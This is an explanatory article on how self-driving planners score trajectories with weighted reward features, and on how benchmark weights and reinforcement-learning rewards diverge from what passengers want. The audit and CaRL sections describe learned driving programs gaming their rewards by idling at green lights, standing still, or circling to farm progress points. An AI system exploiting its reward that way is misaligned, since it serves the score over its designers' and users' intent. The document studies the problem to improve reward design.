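# Weighted-feature reward functions in self-driving car planning, and how they differ from what passengers want

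## How a planner scores and chooses a trajectory

In a self-driving car's software, a perception system determines where the car is and what surrounds it, a prediction system estimates where other road users will go, and a motion planner computes how the car should move over the next few seconds. The planner outputs a trajectory, which specifies the car's planned position and speed at each moment. A controller then operates the steering, throttle and brakes to follow it.

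There are usually many ways to drive the next few seconds without hitting anything, so many self-driving cars choose between candidate trajectories by scoring them. For each trajectory, the planner computes a few numbers, such as how abruptly the acceleration changes or how near the car comes to other vehicles, then multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Engineers choose the weights by hand or fit them to recordings of human driving, but the weights may not match how much discomfort passengers would accept to save a minute. *Human-like Planning of Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Gu, Dolan and Lee, contrasts ordinary driving with racing. A race car planner has a clear aim, the shortest time, while there is no universally accepted criterion for good driving on the road, partly because people's preferences differ.

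### One planning cycle

Planners commonly generate many candidate trajectories, discard the unacceptable ones and choose the best of the rest. *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios in a Frenet Frame* (Werling and Kammel, 2010) describes a version of this method that later planners have adapted, including Frenetix, an open-source planner from the Technical University of Munich described in *FRENETIX* (Trauth, Moller and colleagues, 2024).

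Each cycle of Frenetix starts from the car's current position and motion, the map, the vehicles nearby and a forecast of their movements. Forecasts can include a measure of uncertainty around each predicted position, or they can be very simple. For example, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, assume that every vehicle and pedestrian keeps its current velocity for eight seconds.

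The planner then generates candidate trajectories. It describes the car's position by the distance travelled along a reference path (usually the middle of the lane) and the sideways offset from that path. It lays out a grid of possible end states with different offsets, speeds and durations, and joins the car's present state to each with a smooth curve. For the sideways motion, the curve is a fifth-degree polynomial. The offset, sideways speed and sideways acceleration at the start and end determine its six coefficients. Werling and Kammel chose this type of curve because it minimizes total squared jerk (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes) for a given start state, end state and duration. The planner combines every sideways curve with every lengthwise one to produce the full set. On a fast desktop computer, Frenetix generated, checked and scored 800 trajectories in 8 milliseconds.

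The car cannot physically follow some of these candidates. Frenetix removes any trajectory that exceeds the car's limits on acceleration, curvature (which depends on the maximum steering angle and the distance between the axles), the rate at which curvature changes, or the rate of turning. It scores the rest, sorts them from best to worst score, and checks them in that order until it finds one that hits nothing and stays on the road.

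Frenetix scores trajectories before checking them for collisions because the checks take time, and with a sorted list it can stop at the first candidate that passes. This gives the same result as removing all the unsafe candidates first, which is how *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the procedure. The paper uses Frenetix to drive simulated cars. If no candidate passes, Frenetix looks for the trajectory with the lowest risk, which it computes from the probability of a collision and the harm the collision would do. If it cannot estimate risk, it brakes to a stop.

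The car drives only the start of the chosen trajectory before the planner computes a new one. In *RACP* (2024), which uses receding-horizon planning, the car carries out only the first control input, and the planner then repeats the whole process from the new state with new observations. Werling and Kammel ran their planner on a test car every 100 milliseconds. Frequent replanning adjusts the plan when traffic does not behave as forecast, but if each cycle settles on a slightly different trajectory, the car can overshoot its lane or weave. Werling and Kammel therefore chose their curves and cost function so that, as long as no obstacle interferes, the remainder of the last plan is still the best plan in the next cycle.

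Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan planning challenge with a system whose rule-based core, PDM-Closed, considers only 15 possible trajectories per cycle. It combines five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, with three sideways offsets (one metre left, none, one metre right). It simulates each trajectory for four seconds, scores it and chooses the best. If even the best one would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard. PDM-Closed uses five speeds because a single target speed had produced aggressive driving in some scenes and too little progress in others.

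Other planners use numerical optimisation to search for the best trajectory directly, without a list of candidates. The *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018) relies largely on this method, and Baidu's test cars had driven about 68,000 kilometres with the planner by May 2018. An optimising planner still needs a cost function to minimise and constraints to satisfy.

### Hard constraints and scored features

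A hard constraint is a condition that a trajectory must meet whatever its score. A feature is a number computed from the trajectory that improves or worsens its score. The car's turning circle is a constraint and comfort is a feature, but designers have treated distance to other vehicles both ways.

Werling and Kammel left obstacles out of the score because, in their experience, penalties for being near an obstacle made the parameters hard to adjust and the car's behaviour hard to predict. Instead, they enlarged the car's outline by a safety margin and checked only whether it overlapped an obstacle. They also made the outline grow slightly towards the end of the planned period, which discouraged needlessly close passes without requiring a larger margin throughout.

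Gu and colleagues handle obstacles with a single feature. It is infinite if the path enters the zone where the car would hit the object, which makes it a hard constraint there. It falls off exponentially with distance in a buffer zone around that area and is zero beyond. The nuPlan benchmark, whose scoring Dauner and colleagues follow closely, takes a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar qualities and multiplies it by penalty factors, so a collision with another vehicle reduces the score to zero. Frenetix checks for collisions and also includes their estimated probability in the score. *Motion Planning and Control for Multi Vehicle Autonomous Racing at High Speeds* (2022) describes a racing planner whose designers first treated obstacles as a hard constraint and later added a soft one.

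A collision check has to consider time as well as position, because two vehicles' paths can cross safely if the vehicles reach the crossing at different times. The planner in *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) compares the car's position at 0.1 seconds with every obstacle's predicted position at the same moment, and repeats this for later times along the trajectory. Errors in the predictions can therefore make the check wrong.

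### The weighted sum

For the trajectories that remain, the usual score is

R = −(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ)

where f₁ to fₙ are the features and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. A weight states how much one unit of its feature counts. R is the reward. The sum inside the brackets, without the minus sign, is the cost, so a planner that seeks the highest reward and a planner that seeks the lowest cost are doing the same thing. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), who built a planner at Volkswagen and describe it in *Driving with Style*, write the reward in this form, while Trauth and colleagues write the cost.

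Most features start as something that varies from moment to moment. The car has a certain jerk now and a different one half a second later, whereas the planner needs one number per trajectory in order to compare them. It gets that number by adding up the momentary values, or in continuous time by integrating them. The jerk feature in Frenetix is

f = ∫ (jerk)² dt

over the planned period. Squaring stops positive and negative jerks from cancelling, and it makes abrupt changes expensive. Suppose the car has to change its acceleration by 2 m/s². A jerk of 2 m/s³ for one second does it and adds 2² × 1 = 4 to the feature; a jerk of 1 m/s³ for two seconds also does it and adds only 1² × 2 = 2. Spreading the change over twice the time halves the cost.

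Because cost is integrated over time, a trajectory that lasts longer would accumulate more of it, so Frenetix extends all its candidates to the same duration before comparing them. Integration also lets a planner build a trajectory from segments and keep a running total. The Volkswagen planner does this as it searches forward through sequences of actions, with a discount factor that can make later moments count for less.

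Adding up a feature over a trajectory hides how it varied from moment to moment. Frenetix has a feature for nearness to obstacles that integrates one over the squared distance over time. Half a second at two metres adds 0.5/4 = 0.125, and two seconds at four metres adds 2/16 = 0.125. A passenger might find the first alarming and hardly notice the second, but choosing this feature means treating them as equally bad, whatever weight it is later given.

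Only the ratios between the weights affect which trajectory the planner chooses. If an engineer doubles every weight, every trajectory's cost doubles, and the same trajectory still has the lowest cost. Engineers can therefore choose the overall scale of the weights for convenience. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, give travel time a weight of 1 and express the weights on acceleration and jerk relative to it. Gu and colleagues make their weights sum to 1.

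The ratio between two features' weights is hard to interpret because it depends on the features' units. In one set of tests, Trauth and colleagues gave jerk a weight of 0.1 and collision probability a weight of up to 1,000, but that does not make safety ten thousand times as important as comfort, because the raw features have quite different sizes. They warn that only changes in their weights from one run to the next are meaningful. Gu and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing each feature by its largest value, so that all of them range from 0 to 1.

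### Overtaking a slow truck

This example uses invented numbers to show how the sum works. A car is behind a slow truck on a road where overtaking is possible, and three trajectories have passed the hard constraints. The car can stay behind (A), overtake gently (B) or overtake briskly (C). The features are time lost, discomfort and closeness to other vehicles, and lower is better for all three. The last three columns of the table each give the total cost under a different set of weights, with the weights listed in the same order as the features.

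| Option | Time lost | Discomfort | Closeness | Brisk weights (1, 0.3, 0.3) | Balanced weights (1, 1, 1) | Cautious weights (0.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay behind | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8.6 | 10 | **7** |
| B, overtake gently | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | **8** | 9 |
| C, overtake briskly | 1 | 6 | 5 | **4.3** | 12 | 17 |

For example, the cost of option C under brisk weights is 1 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3. The road, the truck and the candidate trajectories are the same in all three columns, but the planner chooses a different trajectory under each set of weights.

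If the weight on time stays at 1 and discomfort and closeness share a single weight w, the costs are 8 + 2w for A, 3 + 5w for B and 1 + 11w for C. The planner therefore chooses C when w is below 1/3, B when w is between 1/3 and 5/3, and A when w is above 5/3. The brisk weights set w at 0.3, just below the first threshold, so raising w to 0.35 would switch the car to the gentle overtake. Raising it further, from 0.4 to 1.6, would not change the choice. Gu and colleagues also found that several sets of weights typically lead to the same path in their planner.

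Real scenes offer far more than three options. Hard constraints rule out the extremes, such as a swerve the tyres cannot hold or a gap too small for the car, but on an ordinary road many trajectories remain. If a trajectory passes the truck with room to spare, one that runs ten centimetres further left or half a second later is normally safe too. The constraints don't distinguish between these, so the weights determine which one the car takes. Over thousands of planning cycles, these choices produce a driving style, the habitual trade-off between speed, comfort and distance that people often place on a scale from defensive to aggressive. In *PaaS* (2023), a planner for the CARLA driving simulator, the parameters of the cost function set the car's driving style.

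Trauth and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the weights in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre much like the invented one. Their car came up behind a vehicle travelling at a steady 13 metres per second. A higher weight on collision probability made the car pass at a greater sideways distance. When they added a heavy weight on distance to obstacles, the car did not overtake, because the penalty for coming close now exceeded the penalty for driving slowly. In a variant with an oncoming vehicle, a high weight on speed made the car accelerate harder and return to its lane sooner. With a low weight, it could not get past in time, so it pulled back in and overtook about five seconds later. None of these settings caused a collision.

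Werling and Kammel had reported something similar fourteen years earlier, in a simulated highway scene where the car's desired speed was well above that of the traffic. When sideways and lengthwise movement were weighted about equally, the car stayed behind the vehicle in front. When sideways movement had a much smaller weight, the car tended to overtake. Werling and Kammel call its driving reckless for part of that run, although it chose only among trajectories that had passed the collision check.

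Rosbach and colleagues write that the reward in their planner shapes driving style "without compromising safety", because the final trajectory must also satisfy constraints. This is true only to the extent that the constraints and the forecasts behind them are right. Frenetix, using the same untuned weights throughout, solved 1,539 of 1,750 simulated scenarios and collided in 143. Trauth and colleagues attribute about 40 per cent of the collisions to wrong predictions or to other vehicles. In their test with oncoming traffic, the car failed when they switched off either the collision-probability feature or the speed feature. Safety therefore depends partly on the weighted sum, so an engineer cannot set all of the weights by preference alone.

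### Regret

Theiner and colleagues measure the harm done by the wrong weights as regret, the difference between the utility a driving style achieves and the best utility possible. For a single choice of trajectory, regret is how much worse the chosen trajectory scores than the best one available when both are scored with the passenger's own weights.

If a planner has brisk weights and its passenger has balanced ones, the planner picks C, which scores slightly better than B by the planner's weights (4.3 against 4.5, where lower is better). By the passenger's weights, C scores 12 and the best option, B, scores 8, so the regret is 12 − 8 = 4. The planner's own scores don't reveal this regret, since C is the correct choice by its weights. Reward misspecification is the general name for such a gap between the reward a system optimises and what the people concerned want.

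Different weights do not always produce regret. A planner with weights of (1, 0.5, 0.5) weights comfort differently from the balanced passenger, but its costs are 9, 5.5 and 6.5, so it still picks B and the passenger has no regret. In this example, giving a brisk passenger a balanced planner also causes much less regret than giving a balanced passenger a brisk one. The balanced planner picks B, which by the brisk passenger's weights is only 4.5 − 4.3 = 0.2 worse than C.

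Comparing regret between people requires putting their weights on a common scale, because doubling all of a person's weights doubles their regret without changing their choices. With the weights as given, a cautious passenger in the brisk car has a regret of 17 − 7 = 10. If we set everyone's weight on time to 1, the cautious passenger's weights become (1, 3, 3), the costs become 14, 18 and 34, and the regret becomes 20. We can compare this with the balanced passenger's regret of 4, since both are now in units of lost time, if we assume that a lost minute matters equally to both passengers.

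All of these calculations require the passenger's weights. Theiner and colleagues could plot regret because they simulated the passenger and chose its preferences themselves. They note that regret would not be available in a real car, where their method could use only the passenger's judgement of which of two rides was better.

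## Weights set by engineers, and tests that expose bad ones

An engineer who tunes a planner by hand seldom has a passenger's weights to aim for, so they watch how the car drives and adjust the weights until the driving looks right. Gu and colleagues call this process difficult and labour-intensive, and describe designers who work from rules of thumb and subjective feedback, most often their own. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), who present the nuPlan benchmark in *Towards learning-based planning*, likewise write that many projects need "tremendous engineering efforts" to fine-tune a planner.

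### Tuning by hand

For the overtaking example, the engineer first chooses the features (time lost, discomfort and closeness to other vehicles) and guesses their weights, say the brisk ones (1, 0.3, 0.3). In simulation, the car swings out sharply around the truck. The engineer finds this too harsh and raises the weights on discomfort and closeness to 0.5. In the next run, the car overtakes gently. The engineer then reruns other scenes, because the change may have made the car hesitant at junctions, and keeps adjusting the weights until the driving is acceptable in all of them.

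The outcome depends on which scenes the engineer tests. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 both produce the gentle overtake, so this scene cannot show which is nearer to what passengers want. But if the truck were faster, so that staying behind it lost 5 units of time instead of 8, a planner with a weight of 0.5 would still overtake gently, while one with a weight of 1.5 would stay behind. The outcome also depends on the engineer's own idea of harsh driving, which passengers may not share.

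### A published set of weights

Researchers who train driving programs by reinforcement learning often publish the weights in their reward functions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward after each step and gradually learns to collect more total reward. The reward function does the same job as a planner's score, and *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) treats designing one as equivalent to designing a cost function.

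They give the reward from the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator as

r = 1·Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

Each Δ is the change since the previous step. Here d is the distance travelled along the route in metres, v is speed in km/h, c is collision damage from 0 to 1, and s and o are the shares of the car on the pavement and in the other lane.

The weights determine how the features trade off against each other. One metre of progress adds as much reward as a 20 km/h gain in speed. Moving the whole car onto the pavement cancels the reward for two metres of progress. Total collision damage cancels the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress, although the penalty would be larger if the simulator measured damage on a scale with bigger numbers. A collision also ends the drive, so the car loses any reward it would have received afterwards.

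Because the reward is based on changes, the car loses 2 points when it mounts the pavement and regains them when it returns to the road, however long it drove on the pavement.

### What benchmark scores trade

Benchmark designers must also choose weights when they combine several measurements into one score. Their choices can influence the design of planners, as nuPlan's influenced PDM-Closed.

nuPlan starts from recorded traffic in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore and lets a planner drive one of the cars. NAVSIM, a related benchmark, scores a planned trajectory in a recorded scene. *FlowR2A* (2026) sets out the formulas for NAVSIM's two versions. In the table, "multiplies" means that a component scales the whole score, and a number is a weight in the average.

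| Component | nuPlan | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | multiplies | multiplies | multiplies |
| Staying on the drivable area | multiplies | multiplies | multiplies |
| Correct side of the road | multiplies | 0 | multiplies |
| Minimum progress | multiplies | – | – |
| Obeying traffic lights | – | – | multiplies |
| Time to collision | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Progress | 5 | 5 | 5 |
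| Speed limit | 4 | – | – |
| Lane keeping | – | – | 2 |
| Comfort | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Total weight | 16 | 12 | 16 |

*Driving on Registers* (2026) explains why some components are multiplied and others averaged. Good performance elsewhere cannot make up for a zero on a multiplied component, while averaged components allow trade-offs, such as between comfort and progress.

A planner that drives uncomfortably in every nuPlan scene but is otherwise perfect scores 87.5 out of 100, because the comfort test makes up only 2/16 of the score. A planner would lose the same 12.5 points by covering 40 per cent less distance than the recorded human driver, or by exceeding the speed limit by about 1.1 m/s (2.5 mph) throughout every scene.

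The comfort test is also coarse. According to Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, the documentation and software for nuPlan, a drive passes if it stays within fixed limits, including 4.05 m/s² for braking, 2.40 m/s² for speeding up, 4.89 m/s² sideways (about half the acceleration of gravity) and 4.13 m/s³ for lengthwise jerk. A planner that brakes repeatedly at 4 m/s² therefore gets the same comfort score as one that brakes at a mild 2 m/s², but a single moment at 4.1 m/s² fails the test. The time-to-collision component is also pass or fail, with a threshold of 0.95 seconds, and progress stops counting once the car has gone as far as the recorded driver.

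Motional set the comfort limits by examining recordings of expert drivers, so a pass means the motion stayed within the range those drivers used. A pass is weak evidence that a passenger would enjoy the ride. Karnchanachari and colleagues explain the weights only by saying that they reflect the importance of each measurement.

NAVSIM v2 raises comfort's share of the average from 17 per cent in v1 to 25 per cent. Half of the comfort score covers the planned trajectory and the preceding 1.5 seconds of recorded driving, so an abrupt transition between them lowers the score. The other half compares plans made at successive moments and penalises a planner whose plans keep changing. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the new lane-keeping component penalises a car that stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds, except at intersections.

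The overtaking example shows how much the multiplied components matter. Both nuPlan and NAVSIM v2 give a score of zero to a car that travels more than six metres in the oncoming lane in one second, a speed of only 22 km/h. If the road had one lane in each direction, both ways of passing the truck would normally score zero, and staying behind it would score highest whatever the weights on comfort and progress. However, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes that NAVSIM v2 does not penalise a planned trajectory for breaking a rule that the recorded human driver also broke.

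Researchers do not always compute these scores in the same way. Motional's documentation describes driving on the wrong side of the road as a multiplier in its text but lists it with a weight of 5 in its table. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) uses the weighted version, in which the weights total 21. A car that drives into oncoming traffic but does everything else perfectly scores zero under the multiplier version and 76 under the weighted one.

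A single average can also hide a consistent weakness. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a version of the nuPlan benchmark with more realistic simulated traffic, therefore adds the percentage of scenes in which every core component scores above 0.5. The uncomfortable planner with a score of 87.5 would get zero on this measure. Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source driving system, also lists the NAVSIM v2 weights for evaluating trajectories.

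### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. These included every such paper they had found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue when they began, and some from specialist driving venues. They studied ten in detail, all published between 2017 and 2020, and asked the papers' authors for missing information. Their results therefore describe an early period of the field, and research in simulators more than the software in commercial cars.

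They developed eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function, mostly without training anything.

| Check | What the designer looks for | If found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a manner of driving, added without safeguards | Fault |
| Preference ordering | Two drives that people would rank one way and the reward ranks the other | Fault |
| Indifference point | A tolerated crash rate that people would reject | Fault |
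| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour that earns more than good behaviour | Fault |
| Missing attribute | An outcome people care about that does not affect the reward | Fault |
| Redundant attribute | One outcome that counts twice | Warning |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until a particular program drove well | Warning |
| Incomplete description | Unstated details, such as what ends a drive | Warning |

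### A crash against a parked car

To check the preference ordering, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car.

Under the CARLA reward, a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h earns 500 points for distance and 3 for gaining speed. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage, which leaves about 501. A parked car earns nothing, so crashing scores higher than staying parked, though a completed trip would earn 1,003.

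Nine of the ten rewards allowed a comparison between crashing and staying parked. In the tenth paper's task, a collision appeared to be impossible. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total. In most of these, the car earned more points before the crash than the crash penalty took away. Under one reward from 2020, which also penalised standing still very heavily, a parked car ended with about −3,711 points when time ran out, and a car that crashed halfway ended with 175.

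One of the seven papers trained a car for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Without that paper, six of eight rewards still failed. The check does not measure how serious a failure is in practice. A program trained with a faulty reward may still learn to avoid crashes because completing the trip earns even more than crashing.

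### How much risk a reward tolerates

The two remaining rewards ranked a parked car above a certain crash, but a real trip only carries some chance of one. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how likely a crash would have to be before driving scored no better than parking. If G is the total reward for a drive and p is the probability of completing the trip safely, the indifference point is the value of p for which

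G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

In their example, the total reward is −5 for parking, 10 for a successful trip and −10 for a crash. Parking and driving have equal expected reward when −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This gives p = 0.25, or one successful trip for every three crashes. If the car succeeds more often than that, driving has a higher expected reward than parking.

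To compare this with human crash rates, they converted it into distance:

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

Here p / (1 − p) is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half-trip driven before the crash. In the illustration, a one-kilometre route works out to 0.25/0.75 + 0.5 = 0.83 km per crash.

The more cautious of the two rewards belonged to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It penalises collisions more heavily at higher speeds. A successful 40-metre trip scores −31.4, parking scores −120 and a crash scores about −2,342, so p is 0.96, or about 25 successful trips (1.02 km) per crash. The audit's appendix gives −515.71 for the crash, but that figure does not follow from the reward formula or lead to the published p. The other reward, for crossing intersections, had an indifference point of 0.11 km per crash.

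Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes among American drivers. They set a deliberately low standard by multiplying the crash risk of drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, the estimated effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine rewards set a stricter standard. Even with the LeTS-Drive reward, a car that crashed almost 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would score better by driving than by parking.

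The same method shows how large a penalty would have been high enough. The CARLA reward gives about 1,003 points per kilometre, so the crash penalty has to cancel the points earned over the distance the designer wants between crashes. The drunk teenager crashes roughly once per 2,000 km, so even matching that rate would require a penalty of about two million points.

These distances are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds for several papers and ignored discounting, the common practice of counting later rewards for less. The LeTS-Drive and intersection routes were also only tens of metres long and full of hazards, whereas the human figures cover all kinds of road. But the gap is three orders of magnitude, so fairly large errors would not close it. The test is less informative about planners that reject every colliding trajectory outright, but it does apply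 to planners such as Frenetix, which also include collision probability in the weighted sum.

A designer might defend a low crash penalty as deliberate, because a program that has just begun to learn crashes constantly. If the penalty is very large, staying still may earn more reward than trying to drive, and the program may never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but think designers can avoid it by starting the program from a reasonably good driving policy, or by beginning with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. In their view, the true reward describes the task and should not depend on the learner's current skill.

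### Outcomes and hints

Some features measure outcomes that people care about, such as arriving, losing time or being hurt. Others are hints about how to drive, such as a bonus for keeping to the centre of the lane. Adding hints to make learning easier is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it, and thought that two more arguably did. The hints included penalties for changing lanes, turning the steering wheel or coming near other vehicles and, in one paper, a bonus for overtaking.

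Some reward features are hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes. These hints usually go with good driving, but a program that optimizes for the hint itself can drive worse. The lane-change penalty, for example, discourages the car from moving away from a driver who is behaving erratically. Fuel use is different because it is an outcome to be weighed against other outcomes. Saving fuel may also discourage acceleration, but if fuel and collisions both have the right weights, saving fuel will never justify a crash.

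Some forms of shaping guarantee that adding hints to the reward does not change the best way to drive. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee or separated the hints from the true reward. Two acknowledged using hints, and only the racing-game paper discussed the harm they can do. Its cars did not take the best line through bends, partly because the reward favoured staying near the middle of the track.

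Hints can be hard to tell apart from outcomes. Knox and colleagues count rewards for keeping away from other vehicles as shaping, and closeness is one of the three features in the overtaking example. If a designer includes closeness to prevent collisions, it is a hint, and it may count the same risk twice when there is already a collision penalty. But a passenger may dislike passing close to a truck even when there is no danger. In that case closeness measures an outcome, and its weight should reflect how much the passenger dislikes it. The lane-keeping component in NAVSIM v2 could also be either a hint or a measure of an outcome.

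### What trial and error misses

Eight author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written down a weighted sum, trained a program with it, and changed the weights or features until they were satisfied with the result.

This is the same loop that engineers use to tune a planner, but reinforcement learning makes the results harder to interpret. If a planner scores 800 trajectories and picks a bad one, the fault probably lies in the weights, the features or the forecasts. If a trained program drives badly, it may also have failed to learn the behaviour that the reward favours. Changing the weights can hide a weakness in the learning method, and the adjusted reward may then work poorly with another method, a longer training run or different roads. Tuning the weights this way also biases comparisons towards the learning method the designers used.

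Knox and colleagues approve of adjusting hints by trial and error, as long as the designer keeps them separate from the true reward. They also approve of changing the reward when watching the car has changed the designer's view of good driving. For example, if passengers complain that late braking frightens them, an engineer has a good reason to add a feature for it.

In a well-known example from another task, a program travels in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. The audit found no loophole so blatant in driving, possibly because trial and error had already removed the most obvious ones. To look for subtler cases, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive with some undesirable behaviour, editing out only that behaviour, and calculating the total reward for both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole.

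"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reports that all ten rewards it reviewed lacked at least one outcome that matters, a judgement it calls highly subjective. Most covered time, progress and collisions in some form. Fewer included passenger experience, and a reward that omits it treats a jerky ride as no worse than a smooth one. LeTS-Drive penalised acceleration, but not jerk, or braking that is safe but late enough to alarm a passenger. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discounting, time step length and the conditions that end a drive.

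### Pricing features in money

Even an obvious outcome can be hard to turn into a feature. Suppose a reward measures progress as the fraction of the route completed. A taxi service that always drops passengers halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that cancels half of its trips before they start and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the service that cancels. Being left halfway also matters more on some errands, such as collecting urgent medicine, than on others, such as buying a snack.

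Combining features again raises the problem of their different units. Knox and colleagues propose valuing every outcome at what people would pay for it, so that the features can be added without separate weights. They knew of no driving system trained this way, but some of the prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure agencies use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death.

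At that price, an overtake that adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a death costs $1.16. If a passenger would pay $20 to save an hour (an invented figure), the overtake has to save about three and a half minutes to be worthwhile. An engineer can question a price like this much more easily than a weight of 0.3 on an abstract feature.

Even if the weights are expressed in money, someone still has to find out what each passenger would pay for a smoother ride or a wider gap, and the answers will differ. Knox and colleagues considered asking passengers to rate their trips but worried about biased answers and the nuisance of constant surveys. They suggest that whether people choose the same service again might be more informative.

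### Simpler rewards

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) tested the reward from Roach, a popular reinforcement-learning planner from 2021. The reward adds up points for matching the speed, lane position and heading that hand-written rules set at each moment.

They found a loophole of the kind the audit had looked for. With Roach's reward, the car sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The right speed at a red light is zero, so a car stopped there earns full points for speed. Lights in CARLA stay red for long periods and green only briefly, so a car that waits through the green soon earns full points again, with no risk of a collision. In many training runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but the finished program still slowed down as it approached green lights.

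Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a reward based almost entirely on how much of the route the car completes:

reward per step = progress × (soft penalties) − T

Progress is the percentage of the route covered in a step, so a whole trip is worth 100. Each soft penalty is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the progress reward while the car is, for example, speeding or giving an uncomfortable ride. A serious violation such as a collision ends the drive and adds a penalty T, which is 1 for collisions and running red lights and 0 for everything else. Because the total is limited to 100, the car cannot earn more by waiting.

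The comparison used CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each violation. When the program learned from small batches of experience, Roach's reward led to a score of 34 and the simple reward to 21. With batches four times as large, the simple reward's score rose to 38 and Roach's fell to 2. Many of the cars trained with Roach's reward had stopped driving, because they earned reward for standing still in the correct position and facing the right way.

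The best scores for the two rewards, 38 and 34, are close given the variation between training runs. The simple reward's main advantage was that it allowed much larger training runs. With 300 million steps of experience instead of 10 million, and even larger batches, the driving score rose from 31 to 64. A rule-based planner with advance information about the test scenarios reached 73. On nuPlan with non-reactive traffic, CaRL scored 91.3, slightly below PDM-Closed at 92.8 and a replay of the human driver's own trajectory at 93.5. nuPlan keeps simulating after the car finishes its route, so Jaeger and colleagues had to add a small constant bonus to the reward to give the car a reason to keep driving safely.

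The new reward still fails the comparison between a crash and a parked car. Leaving soft penalties aside, a car that crashes halfway earns 50 points for progress and loses 1, for a total of 49, while a parked car earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small on purpose, so that a car still learning to drive would not lose points for setting off. They rely on a clean trip earning 100, the best result available. This works when the car can learn to complete the trip safely. In severe weather, when a human driver might decide not to go, the reward would still favour setting off.

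Even with most of the weights removed, the designer still has to make trade-offs by choosing how much each soft penalty reduces the reward. CaRL's reward also has no term for time, so any urgency comes from discounting. With its discount factor of 0.99, a point earned 100 steps later counts for 37 per cent as much (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The discount factor in effect determines how much the car hurries, but it is a standard setting for the learning algorithm and isn't based on how much a passenger minds being late.

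Comfort received the least attention. CARLA's driving score does not measure it, and there are no human reference values for comfortable driving with the simulator's vehicle physics. Jaeger and colleagues set wide limits that the program could easily meet, and they warn that the ride might not be comfortable in a real car. They write that comfort is subjective, so the limits have to come from human data.

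## Weights learned from human driving

The weights can be set using demonstrations, which are recordings of a person driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well". They compared this to teaching a young adult to drive, where demonstrating is much easier than describing a reward.

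Learning weights from demonstrations can also save engineers time. In *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis that grew out of work at Volkswagen, Rosbach (2024) notes that engineers may have to retune the weights whenever they change a feature or a system parameter, and that they often limit the number of features to keep hand tuning manageable. In *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) compared hand tuning with learning from demonstration, both in simulation and on a real autonomous vehicle. The learned settings produced better driving and took less of the expert's time.

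*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides learning from demonstrations into two main types, behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In behaviour cloning, a program learns to do what the driver did in each situation. Its main weakness, as Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *TreeIRL*, is that small errors accumulate until the car is in a situation the recordings never covered. IRL instead infers the reward that would explain the driver's behaviour, and the planner then looks for the trajectory with the highest reward in each new scene. If the reward is a weighted sum, engineers choose the features and IRL supplies the weights.

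### Matching a driver's features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver is trying, not always successfully, to maximise a weighted sum of known features. They add up each feature over the demonstration, counting later moments for less, and call the resulting list the feature expectations, μ. The total reward for a way of driving is w·μ, the sum of each feature's total multiplied by its weight.

If a planner's feature totals match the driver's, the two earn the same reward whatever the weights are. An approximate match is enough. If the distance between the two lists is at most ε, then

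|w·μ(planner) − w·μ(driver)| ≤ ε

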